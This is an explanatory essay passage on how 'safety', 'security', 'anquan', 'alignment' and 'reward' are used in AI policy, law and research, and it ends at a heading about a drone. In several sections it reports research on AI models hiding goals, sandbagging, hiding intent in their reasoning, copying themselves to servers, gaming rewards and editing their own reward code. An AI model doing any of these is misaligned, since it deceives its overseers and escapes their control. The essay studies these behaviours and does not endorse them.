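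She gives an example from driverless cars. The system requirement is that the car gets into the right lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross into a lane if this would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and moves into a lane 20 metres ahead of a van doing 30 (108 km/h), which is legal on this road. If the car keeps its speed and the van's driver reacts instantly, the van must brake at a rate of at least

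(30 − 20)² ÷ (2 × 20) = 2.5 metres per second squared

to avoid hitting it. The car has met its system requirement and broken the safety requirement. A gap of 25 metres would have brought the figure down to exactly 2. The engineer who wrote the safety rule had to think about the van, which doesn't appear in the system requirement at all.

Khlaaf also objects to borrowing methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a machine might fail and what would follow. It suits hardware, whose parts often fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. If two independent valves in a pump each stick on one day in 1,000, the chance that both stick on the same day is one in a million. Software errors come from the design, so a second copy of the dosing model would add no protection because it would recommend the same wrong dose. Singhal makes the related point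 that all copies of an AI model share the same defects.

Khlaaf thinks developers should instead specify the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, as makers of driverless cars do, and assess the hazards within those limits. For the dosing system, these conditions might be adult patients, a list of approved drugs and a pharmacist on duty. A general chatbot has no such limits, and she argues that it has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its overall risk. This seems to be her most useful criticism. It means that the claim "the model is safe" is incomplete unless it specifies what the model is for.

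Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the best reply to the general idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, though they don't address Khlaaf's paper in particular. If the field consisted only of work that uses engineering methods, it would exclude philosophical research on what goals an AI system should have, estimates of the risk from power-seeking AI, and proposals to license large training runs, all of which aim to prevent harm. Standard methods also work best when engineers know what a machine is for and roughly how it can fail, but some researchers worry about AI that develops goals nobody gave it. Philosophers who identify that possibility are finding a hazard, even if they don't use engineering methods.

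Khlaaf's own definition partly supports this reply, because it includes harm from a system that fails to do what its designers intended. Work on making AI follow intentions can therefore reduce risk, even though success wouldn't prove a product safe. Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish "AI safety", the name of a research field, from "safe", a description of a product. The field can reasonably include anyone who tries to prevent harm, but a company that tells a hospital its product is safe is using the word as engineers do, and Khlaaf is right that it needs the kind of evidence engineers require. Her stronger accusation, that the confusion has let developers abdicate responsibility, is less well supported, because she argues for it mainly by comparing definitions.

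Singhal makes a similar criticism of the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. The developer sets the limits and mostly checks whether the model stays within them, which resembles enforcing a security policy. Safety in the engineers' sense would require evidence that the whole system, including its users, poses a risk that society accepts. Singhal compares the developers' approach to locking a gun in a safe that only its owner can open, which secures the gun but doesn't make a society safe from shootings.

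The argument about who decides is persuasive. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it largely leaves developers to judge how much risk of such harm is acceptable. The claim that the frameworks are therefore about security goes too far. They are better described as incomplete safety measures, because developers choose their biological and chemical thresholds based on the harm that might follow, and Singhal accepts that restricting a model's tools can reduce real danger.

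### London: from Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office. Yet Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start".

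According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, remained concerned that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. The institute would test models wherever they came from. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them, and that the government must not ignore this.

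Loss of control is hard to fit into the engineers' idea of security, because a model can escape control without an attacker. The AI Security Institute kept working on the problem anyway. The trade association techUK (2025) reported that the institute's research agenda of 6 May listed AI alignment and control as one of three priorities. The institute's risk areas also include autonomous systems, effects on society and AI's influence on people. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. Its website still describes the goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

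The government did change the institute's remit by excluding bias and free speech and adding a crime team, but most of the rest changed only in name. It is less clear whether the exclusion ended any actual work, and Hogarth is not a neutral source because he was defending the new name. Qi and colleagues had observed in 2024 that the institute's own definitions of safety and security roughly matched the engineers' distinction. Under those definitions, an "AI Security Institute" would mainly protect AI systems from attackers. The new name makes more sense if "security" means national security, extended to cover crime and accidents that are serious enough.

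The government has since extended the word further. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight. A bill written largely with hackers in mind might then apply to a power cut that no person intended. This could work well, since a hospital needs electricity whatever caused the failure. But if the final text defined an incident as an attack, it could exclude the loss-of-control cases that ministers want to add.

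In his speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), named "the safety of the British public" as his non-negotiable priority. Ministers evidently still use both "safety" and "security", and so does the press. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* used the institute's old name more than a year after the change. It also reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI ending the human species within ten years at over 10%.

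### Washington: neither word in the name

On 3 June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". It also assigned the centre tasks that were largely about national security.

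The centre stayed within NIST and continued several kinds of work from the old institute. Its tasks included voluntary agreements with developers, guidelines and tests of AI capabilities. The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The old institute had described its purpose more broadly, as helping people understand and mitigate the risks of advanced AI. The list of tasks doesn't mention loss of control, although Britain had kept it, and officials could exclude that risk as not "demonstrable" if they consider it speculative.

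CAISI's other tasks went beyond risk reduction. It was to assess the state of international AI competition, look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An official could succeed at the last task without making any AI system safer or more secure.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing in July, saw a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Good evidence supports part of each account, because the testing continued while the government added commercial and diplomatic aims. The American change was larger on paper than the British one, where the new name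 suggests a bigger break than the institute's work shows.

### One Chinese word for both

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, as can German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* describes English as one of the few languages that separate the two. Context usually makes the meaning clear, as when a Chinese speaker talks about food or a border, but it often doesn't with AI because the same model can present both kinds of problem.

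In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, translates the title as "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" and finds them strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to test for severe threats, be open about what models can and cannot do, and have internal structures for managing risk, sometimes in identical language. Singer sees "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers, but notes that the Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, while the Seoul text concentrates on dangers so serious that a company should stop.

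Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, objects that the consensus may be an illusion. The companies published their pledge in Chinese and English, and the English version promises "AI safety and security". Colville interprets the Chinese word using a national standard that the government issued in 2025 with input from 10 of the 17 companies. The standard lists 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. In sample questions linked to the standard, academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism.

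Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's recommended some programmes but added official ones. In the sample questions, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture fall under "undermining national unity", so an evasive answer counts as safe. A Western tester would probably mark the same answer as a failure, because the model withheld harmless information.

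This evidence shows that *anquan* includes political control, but not that the companies meant only that when they signed the pledge, because any company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to meet the government's standards whatever else it worries about. The standard also covers more than political control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of an earlier standard that some of the more than 30 risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to Chinese censorship. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that Chinese testing bodies look both for outputs that harm the country's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals.

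Both readings are therefore partly right. The pledge is decent evidence that Chinese companies accept some of the same procedures as Western ones, such as adversarial testing before release. It is weak evidence that they agree about which answers are dangerous, since a company could keep its promise to test by asking about Taiwan, nerve gas or both. Chalmers's method of replacing the disputed word would help. If each side listed the outputs it was testing for, both lists would include chemical weapons, but they would differ on Taiwan.

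Official English versions of Chinese documents don't settle whether to use "safety" or "security", because they vary. China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) chose "safety" for the title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), but the text uses "safety risks", "data security" and the heading "Safety and security risks". Its safety risks include both threats to "ideological security" and the possibility that AI will copy itself and try to seize control from humans. An English reader might take the first for censorship and the second for AI safety.

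China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, founded in February 2025, has a name whose word order also changes in translation. The Chinese name puts development before *anquan*, while the English one is "China AI Safety and Development Association", so foreign partners see safety first. Neither name is false, but the English one suits an organisation whose main job, according to Singer and colleagues, is to represent China abroad.

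American translators have had to make similar choices about whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) used "security" even in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's fears about AI, topics that most English-speaking researchers would now call safety. CSET later translated a draft national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translated it once as part of "Cybersecurity" and once as "Safety".

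The ambiguity would be most serious in an agreement that imposes duties. Suppose the United States and China promised to tell each other within a day about any serious AI *anquan* incident, and the English text said "safety incident". American officials might expect a report if a model had copied itself to an outside server. Chinese officials could think the clause also covered a chatbot that had spread criticism of the Party. The two governments could avoid this by listing the events to report, starting with those they both already fear.

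## Alignment

Like *anquan*, *alignment* can hide a disagreement, even among English speakers. An AI researcher may use it to mean that a chatbot follows instructions, that a product doesn't make social problems worse, or that some future AI won't seize power. Officials routinely use the word to mean bringing one rule or standard into line with another.

The EU AI Act contains both the officials' meaning and a research one. According to Recital 12 in the European Commission's online copy, the definition of an AI system should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations", such as the OECD. Recital 110 concerns models whose behaviour may not match "human intent". A ministry's head of AI alignment could therefore be someone who compares statutes or someone who tests whether models deceive people. Context usually shows whether a speaker means the officials' sense or a research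 one, but it helps much less in distinguishing the research meanings from each other, because they all describe AI that behaves well in some respect.

### From future AI to chatbots

Researchers first used the term "alignment" when they were worried about AI far more capable than any that existed. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper, dates the earliest uses to 2014 and the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. The term replaced "Friendly AI", which some researchers thought made the problem sound too narrow. Its early promoters disagreed about what it covered. Some meant the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe, while others meant only whether an AI tries to do what people want.

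*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by someone who works on existential risk from AI, says that most AI researchers at first ignored the problem or found it silly. That changed with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3 could already translate. If a user typed a list that paired "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and ended with "Apple", it would add "Pomme". But it didn't follow instructions, so a user who asked for a translation might get another question back. Further training made it translate on request, and researchers called this training "alignment" too.

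The essay objects that "alignment" first meant getting an AI to want what people want, but came to mean getting it to do what they want. A model that tries to translate a Basque poem and fails has an alignment problem only in the newer sense. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, described language models that produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text as "not aligned with their users".

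Between 2023 and 2025, other researchers extended the word to society, proposing "thick", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment. In this sense, a video app that works exactly as its designers intended can still be misaligned if it keeps people watching by making them addicted or more polarised.

### What is aligned, and with what

Jha and colleagues note that the word "alignment" describes a relation between two things, so anyone who uses it should be able to say what they want to align and with what. They find three common answers, which they call alignment ideals.

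| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure on particular tasks | The developer's intentions | Nothing in particular, though arguably incompetence |
| Social judiciousness | AI in the settings where people use it | An outside moral or social standard | Incompetence or misdirected competence |
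| Takeover avoidance | The goals that a very capable AI pursues | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | Misdirected competence |

The last column shows what the paper calls threat models. The term is broader here than in security, because the harm need not come from an attacker. It can come from a system's incompetence, as when a face-recognition program misidentifies darker-skinned people because its training photographs included too few of them, or from its competence, as when a powerful company uses a highly persuasive model to change people's opinions.

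Alignment in the sense of takeover avoidance is a concern only about highly competent systems. An AI much more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would have a reason to hide those goals until nobody could stop it, so good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of good goals. Alignment in the sense of task reliability is almost the reverse, because it counts a system as misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. By that standard, a chess program that fails to win from a winning position is slightly misaligned, which few people who worry about takeover would accept.

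The question of what is being aligned has more answers than the table suggests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately. The other has instructions to ask first about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies. As with the hospital's dosing system, a test of the model alone would miss the difference. They write this as

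B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour people encounter, M the model, S the software and instructions around it, and C the circumstances of use.

They also reviewed 11 standard tests and found that none scored whether an answer helps users check it. In a blinded comparison of 180 conversations with three frontier models, instructions to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. They chose the tests themselves, so the review doesn't prove that nobody measures this. The medical example doesn't depend on the review, though, and it supports their request that every claim about alignment specify whether the evidence concerns a model, its responses, longer interactions or a system in use.

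### Hallucinations under the three ideals

Jha and colleagues mainly argue that the three ideals can conflict, so work that improves alignment in one sense may damage it in another. Their central example is an attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that a model generates as if they were facts.

Reducing a model's hallucinations improves task reliability, because users want correct answers. It should also improve social judiciousness, because the model spreads less misinformation. But someone concerned with takeover may object because the model becomes more competent. A more accurate model could also better understand its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. If it had bad goals, it could use that understanding to evade oversight or to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. From this point of view, fewer hallucinations may be undesirable unless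 the developer adds specific countermeasures.

How far the argument works depends on how developers reduce hallucinations. Suppose a chatbot gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and makes up answers to the other 200. One team improves its knowledge, so it gets 950 right and makes up answers to 50. Another team trains it to admit when it is unsure. It now declines 250 questions, of which it would have got 150 wrong and 100 right, leaving 700 correct answers and 50 made-up ones. Both teams cut hallucinations from 20% of questions to 5%.

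For task reliability, the first method is clearly better, while the second gives users 100 fewer correct answers. Both methods remove 150 falsehoods, which matters most for social judiciousness, though people may also check a more reliable chatbot less often. The worry about takeover applies more to the first method, because it increases the model's knowledge. The second adds no knowledge of the world but improves the model's ability to judge its own limits, which might help it to scheme. That ability might equally make the model easier to supervise, because people could put more trust in its reports about its work.

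The example therefore shows that a conflict is possible, but not that it always occurs or how large it is. Jha and colleagues list how much the ability to scheme increases as hallucinations decrease as a question for future research.

Another of their examples is more convincing because the damage comes directly from the fix, whether or not general competence is dangerous. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer might train a model not to write anything objectionable there. OpenAI researchers warned in 2025 that this can teach a model "to hide its intent". The visible behaviour improves, which looks like success for task reliability, but overseers lose a warning sign.

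The paper explains such cases by distinguishing positive alignment, which means having the properties people want, from negative alignment, which means lacking the properties they don't want. The two can be logically equivalent, since "everything the AI does is wanted" means the same as "the AI does nothing unwanted". They differ in practice because developers check different things for each. A team can test a model on 500 mathematics problems, but nobody can list everything the model should never do. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models from 2025, made up more answers to questions about people than its earlier GPT-4.5 did, which a developer looking only at mathematics scores would have missed.

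### "Alignment with human intent" in EU law

*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models. The same words appear in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU endorsed. Neither text defines them. A *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* published by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, observed that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined".

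The term "alignment" doesn't specify whose intent counts. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) describes alignment as making systems act in accordance with "their developer's goals and interests", and covers conflicts between different people's values in a separate section. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 says misalignment means conflict with "human intentions or values". If an insurer developed a chatbot to talk lonely pensioners into buying policies they don't need, and it succeeded, the chatbot would be aligned by the scientific report's definition. By the briefing's definition, it would fit its makers' intentions but violate most people's values. The phrase "human intent" doesn't settle whether the chatbot is aligned, because it could refer to the insurer's intent or the pensioners'.

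The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risk, is more precise. It lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate model tendencies, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the second. It also lists hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance as separate items. The glossary doesn't define alignment, although the Code avoids another overloaded term by using "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling", because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

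The code also makes "intent" more concrete by requiring model specifications, documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the research organisation GovAI, proposes criteria for judging them, including whether developers have supplied the standing instructions for every product built on the model. A regulator can compare a model's behaviour with its specification, but the specification records what the developer intended, which may not be what users or the public want.

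### Two audits, one label

Jha and colleagues criticise the AI Act for not distinguishing between the ideals. They argue that officials who demanded an alignment audit would have no principled way to choose between methods as different as testing for demographic bias and testing for the ability to self-replicate.

Suppose two firms audit the same model. The first submits 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compares the recommendations. The second gives the model routine maintenance work in a sealed copy of a company's network and checks whether it copies itself to another server. The developer intended neither favouritism nor copying, so both firms can truthfully say they tested alignment with human intent. If the model treats all names equally but copies itself in 5 of 200 runs, the first firm will report that it is aligned and the second that it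 is not. A hospital that saw only the first report could buy the model without knowing that it might copy itself to other servers.

The second firm also has to choose its test carefully. An audit of self-replication capability, which is the paper's example, is not strictly an audit of alignment, because it tests whether a model can copy itself rather than whether it does so unasked. A perfectly aligned model might have the ability and never use it. The code of practice makes the same distinction, listing self-replication under capabilities and misalignment under tendencies.

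The recital is also clearer than the criticism suggests, because it connects alignment with control and, in the same sentence, names self-replication and "harmful bias and discrimination" as separate risks. Under *Recital 114* (Mishcon de Reya's copy), developers should perform "the necessary model evaluations", including adversarial testing. Officials can therefore ask for a bias test or a self-replication test without calling either an alignment audit. Confusion seems more likely in a contract or press release that uses "alignment" without listing the risks.

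People who agree on what every term means can still disagree about which risks deserve most attention. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the draft's selected risks omitted harmful bias and discrimination, although Recital 110 names them. As CSET explains, the final code is voluntary and specifies four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists self-replication as a source of loss of control, but mentions discrimination only as an example to consider when looking for other risks. A developer that follows the code therefore has more discretion over auditing for discrimination than over auditing for self-replication.

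### Whether the ideals really compete

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that a single concept of alignment covers all these concerns, or that the disagreements are only about values. They reply that if an intervention helps one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can include both, just as nothing can be both red and green all over.

Alignment could be a single ideal even if its parts sometimes conflict. A good car, for example, needs both safety and fuel economy, though heavier doors may make it safer in a crash and increase its fuel consumption. Anyone weighing such a trade-off in alignment still has to measure the parts separately, because a single score would hide it.

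Researchers who prefer alignment ideals other than preventing an AI takeover don't necessarily find one implausible, even though hardly anyone wants it to happen. Some do call the danger nonsense, and their disagreement is about facts. But a researcher could think a takeover quite possible and still work on biased medical software, because she gives more moral weight to people it is harming now or believes she can do more good there.

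A milder objection is that the ideals sometimes conflict, but too rarely to matter much. The paper concedes that some projects, such as filtering training data or letting outsiders test models, serve several ideals. It replies that outside tests vary so much that officials could order the wrong one, and that it has found no published argument that the ideals are broadly compatible. Ordering the wrong test wastes effort, but it doesn't make progress towards one ideal harmful to another. The lack of an argument for compatibility doesn't show that conflicts are common either, and neither side has counted them.

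The last objection is that the paper offers no surveys, interviews or citation data. Jha and colleagues answer that researchers need clear concepts before they can measure whether those concepts conflict. That is a good defence of writing a conceptual paper, and it supports the cautious claim that some interventions may help one ideal and harm another, but it doesn't support stronger claims about how AI research works in practice.

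### How separate the research communities are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured a related question, how much researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The study is about who writes papers with whom, although Jha and colleagues describe it as a study of citations.

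The study's headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. Random pairing would give roughly half, so the divide is real. But the figure seems to leave out everyone who has worked on both subjects, and they make up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51%. The study reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That is 491 out of 591, which already gives 83.1% without counting anyone outside those two groups.

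Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are connected in five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The share is slightly lower for pairs of ethics researchers, though, at 15.0%.

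The study sorted papers by topic, so it does not show what their authors mean by "alignment". Co-authorship also does not show who reads whom, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. The two papers draw nearly opposite lessons from the same numbers. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks and mixed review panels, while Jha and colleagues consider such plans for unity premature and suggest separate reviewers for each kind of alignment. Specialist reviewers would probably judge most papers better, but a paper on whether fewer hallucinations make scheming easier would need reviewers from both groups.

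### Qualified terms

Jha and colleagues recommend narrower labels for work on current systems. Researchers who worry about takeover can't yet experiment on superhuman AI, so they often study the apparent preferences of existing models. For this work, Jha and colleagues suggest the term "preference alignment", which means that a system has something like preferences and that these are desirable by some stated standard. A sceptic could then question whether the model has preferences at all without first arguing about takeover. One drawback is that many machine learning researchers already use the term to mean training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

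For social concerns, the paper recommends specifying whether the harm comes from faulty training data or misuse. The difference matters for face recognition. Researchers found racial bias in IBM's software, which the company had also tested with the New York police. More varied training photographs could reduce the errors, but they would also help the police track darker-skinned people more accurately. Someone who objected to the surveillance itself might prefer to leave the errors uncorrected.

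*The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* (Grietzer, 2024), an essay inspired by Jha's earlier writing, argues that the vocabulary itself creates "bias and confusion". *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes replacing the word with two terms: "aimability", roughly the ability to point an AI at a goal, and "goalcraft", the choice of a good goal. It cites informal Twitter polls in which people were about evenly split over whether "alignment" covered both. Such polls are weak evidence, but they suggest that even interested readers don't share a definition.

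*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* uses the more familiar pair "intent alignment" and "value alignment". A translation app needs only the first, whereas an agent that acts on its own initiative may need the second. The essay also separates alignment from assurance, the problem of knowing whether a system is aligned. It argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it usually means that the model seems aligned to its own staff. This is a useful correction, and it fits Khlaaf's point that meeting a requirement doesn't prove a product safe. But the essay goes too far in suggesting that all the confusions it lists make the situation look better than it is. Confusing alignment with competence can make it look worse, for example by making a chatbot that gets a date wrong sound dangerous.

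For a regulator or a buyer, a plain description of the test results is often better than any of these labels. The first audit firm could report that changing the applicant's name did not change the model's recommendation in any of 1,000 pairs. The second could report that the model copied itself without being asked in 5 of 200 runs. A hospital could then tell which tests it still had to request.

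## Reward, policy, agent and hallucination

*Policy*, *reward* and *return* are technical terms in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which engineers score a program's behaviour and use the scores to change it. A hospital cleaning robot's policy is the part of its program that selects its next movement, whereas a health minister's policy on clean hospitals is a plan for what the government will do. Developers of frontier models rely on reinforcement learning, so officials encounter its terms in safety reports. A researcher might write that "the policy learned to maximise reward" without noticing that outsiders could misunderstand both nouns.

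### How reinforcement learning uses the words

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever selects the actions. At each step it receives a description of its situation, and its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, determines what it does next. A policy can be a short list of instructions or a neural network with billions of weights. The reward is the number that a scoring program gives to that step. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

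G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a point earned one step later counts as 0.9 and a point earned two steps later as 0.81, much as investors discount future income. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, so a good policy may include steps that earn nothing if they lead to larger rewards later.

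Suppose a cleaning robot is in a corridor with three pieces of litter. It can move one piece per step, and its manufacturer gives it 1 point whenever it puts a piece in the bin. The manufacturer wants it to bin all three pieces and stop, which gives a return of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

But the robot can also take a piece out of the bin, for no points, and put it back for another point. If it clears the corridor and then does this forever, the return is

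2.71 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸ + … ≈ 6.16

The highest-scoring policy is therefore to keep making litter and clearing it up. The manufacturer can fix this by deducting a point for each piece the robot removes. The deduction comes one step before the new point, so each repetition now loses slightly more than it gains and stopping is again the best policy.

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. It is harder to prevent when nobody can write down the right score, as when judging how helpful a chatbot's answer is. Engineers may then train a second model to estimate what people want and use its estimates as the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* warns that optimising a learned reward can be dangerous because the reward may fail to account for side effects or may encourage a system to seek power.

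The phrase has since spread to the press. TechRadar ran Cawley's (2026) news story *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, about how often new models cheat on complex tasks, with the summary line "The end of reward hacking?" An engineer could object that a finished model normally receives no reward while it works, so it has none to hack. The looser usage is harmless if readers take it to mean cheating in general. But the technical term covers both a program that finds an unintended way to score well, like the litter robot, and one that interferes with the scoring itself, for example by overwriting the file that holds its points. Developers have reported many unintended shortcuts and very little tampering, so a headline about reward hacking is usually about shortcuts, the less alarming kind.

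### Whether a trained model wants reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the way reinforcement learning works doesn't imply that a robot trained with it wants the points it receives as reward. The word "reward" can suggest that it does, because in everyday English a reward is something pleasant that people work to get.

Suppose that when the robot sees litter, its policy gives it a 50% chance of picking the litter up. A single weight, w, sets this chance by the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ʷ), and w starts at 0. The robot happens to pick up a piece and gets a reward of 1. A common type of training rule then adjusts the weight:

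change in w = learning rate × reward × (1 − chance of the action taken)

With a learning rate of 1, the change is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the robot's chance of picking up litter to 62%. The reward was a multiplier in this one calculation, and the computer can now discard it. The robot's program still consists of one weight that affects how it responds to litter, and nothing in the program represents points.

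Turner therefore suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which describes what the number does without suggesting pleasure. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. A high return in training doesn't show that an agent is a reward optimiser. Once the manufacturer deducts a point for each piece the robot removes from the bin, a policy that aims at clean corridors and one that aims at points both score 2.71. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main goal.

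He also answers an argument based on theorems proving that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. The proofs depend on conditions that real systems don't meet, such as trying every action. A robot that tried every action would soon drive down the stairs. A robot that never took litter out of the bin during training would have no way to discover the extra points.

Experts make the mistake too. Turner says he still believed it despite writing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He quotes a standard textbook that defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". That is a reasonable description of the engineers' problem, but it is easy to read as describing the trained program's motives. The philosopher de Font Reaulx writes that reward, in theories of human and animal behaviour, is expected both to provide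 the signal that changes behaviour and to be what the agent is trying to achieve. Economists and biologists use the word in another way. According to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, several disciplines treat reward as a numerical stand-in for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. The number used to train a chatbot has to provide the signal that changes its behaviour, but it need not be the chatbot's goal or measure what anything is worth.

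This shows that training need not produce a model whose goal is reward, but not that it never will. Turner restricted his claim to one family of training methods and acknowledged that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model, as training for today's chatbots does. The omission matters because a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about AI and rewards. If it starts a task by reasoning about how to get a high score and then gets one, training may reinforce that reasoning. Critics add that a simple training rule can produce a network that does its own planning, and that such a network could plan to get reward.

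Recent models sometimes think about how people score them. OpenAI reported an increase in what it calls "metagaming", in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario it was given. The company cautions that it may be hard to tell whether a model cares about these things for their own sake or as a means to something else. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered which behaviour its training would reinforce, and in some cases asked for a negative reward for its own work. These requests are good evidence that the model could reason about reward, but a model that simply wanted reward would be unlikely to ask for less of it.

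Anthropic researchers tested for tampering more directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model edited the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The result supports Turner's view for that model, although a capable system that cared about reward might also have reasons to leave the code alone.

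A briefing for ministers could fairly say that some models reason about their rewards, and that this might become dangerous. It shouldn't say that reinforcement learning, by definition, makes models want reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to make the debate more empirical by measuring which traits become more common during training and which pressures cause the change. Regulators could use such measurements without first deciding what, if anything, a model wants.

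### The drone that attacked its operator

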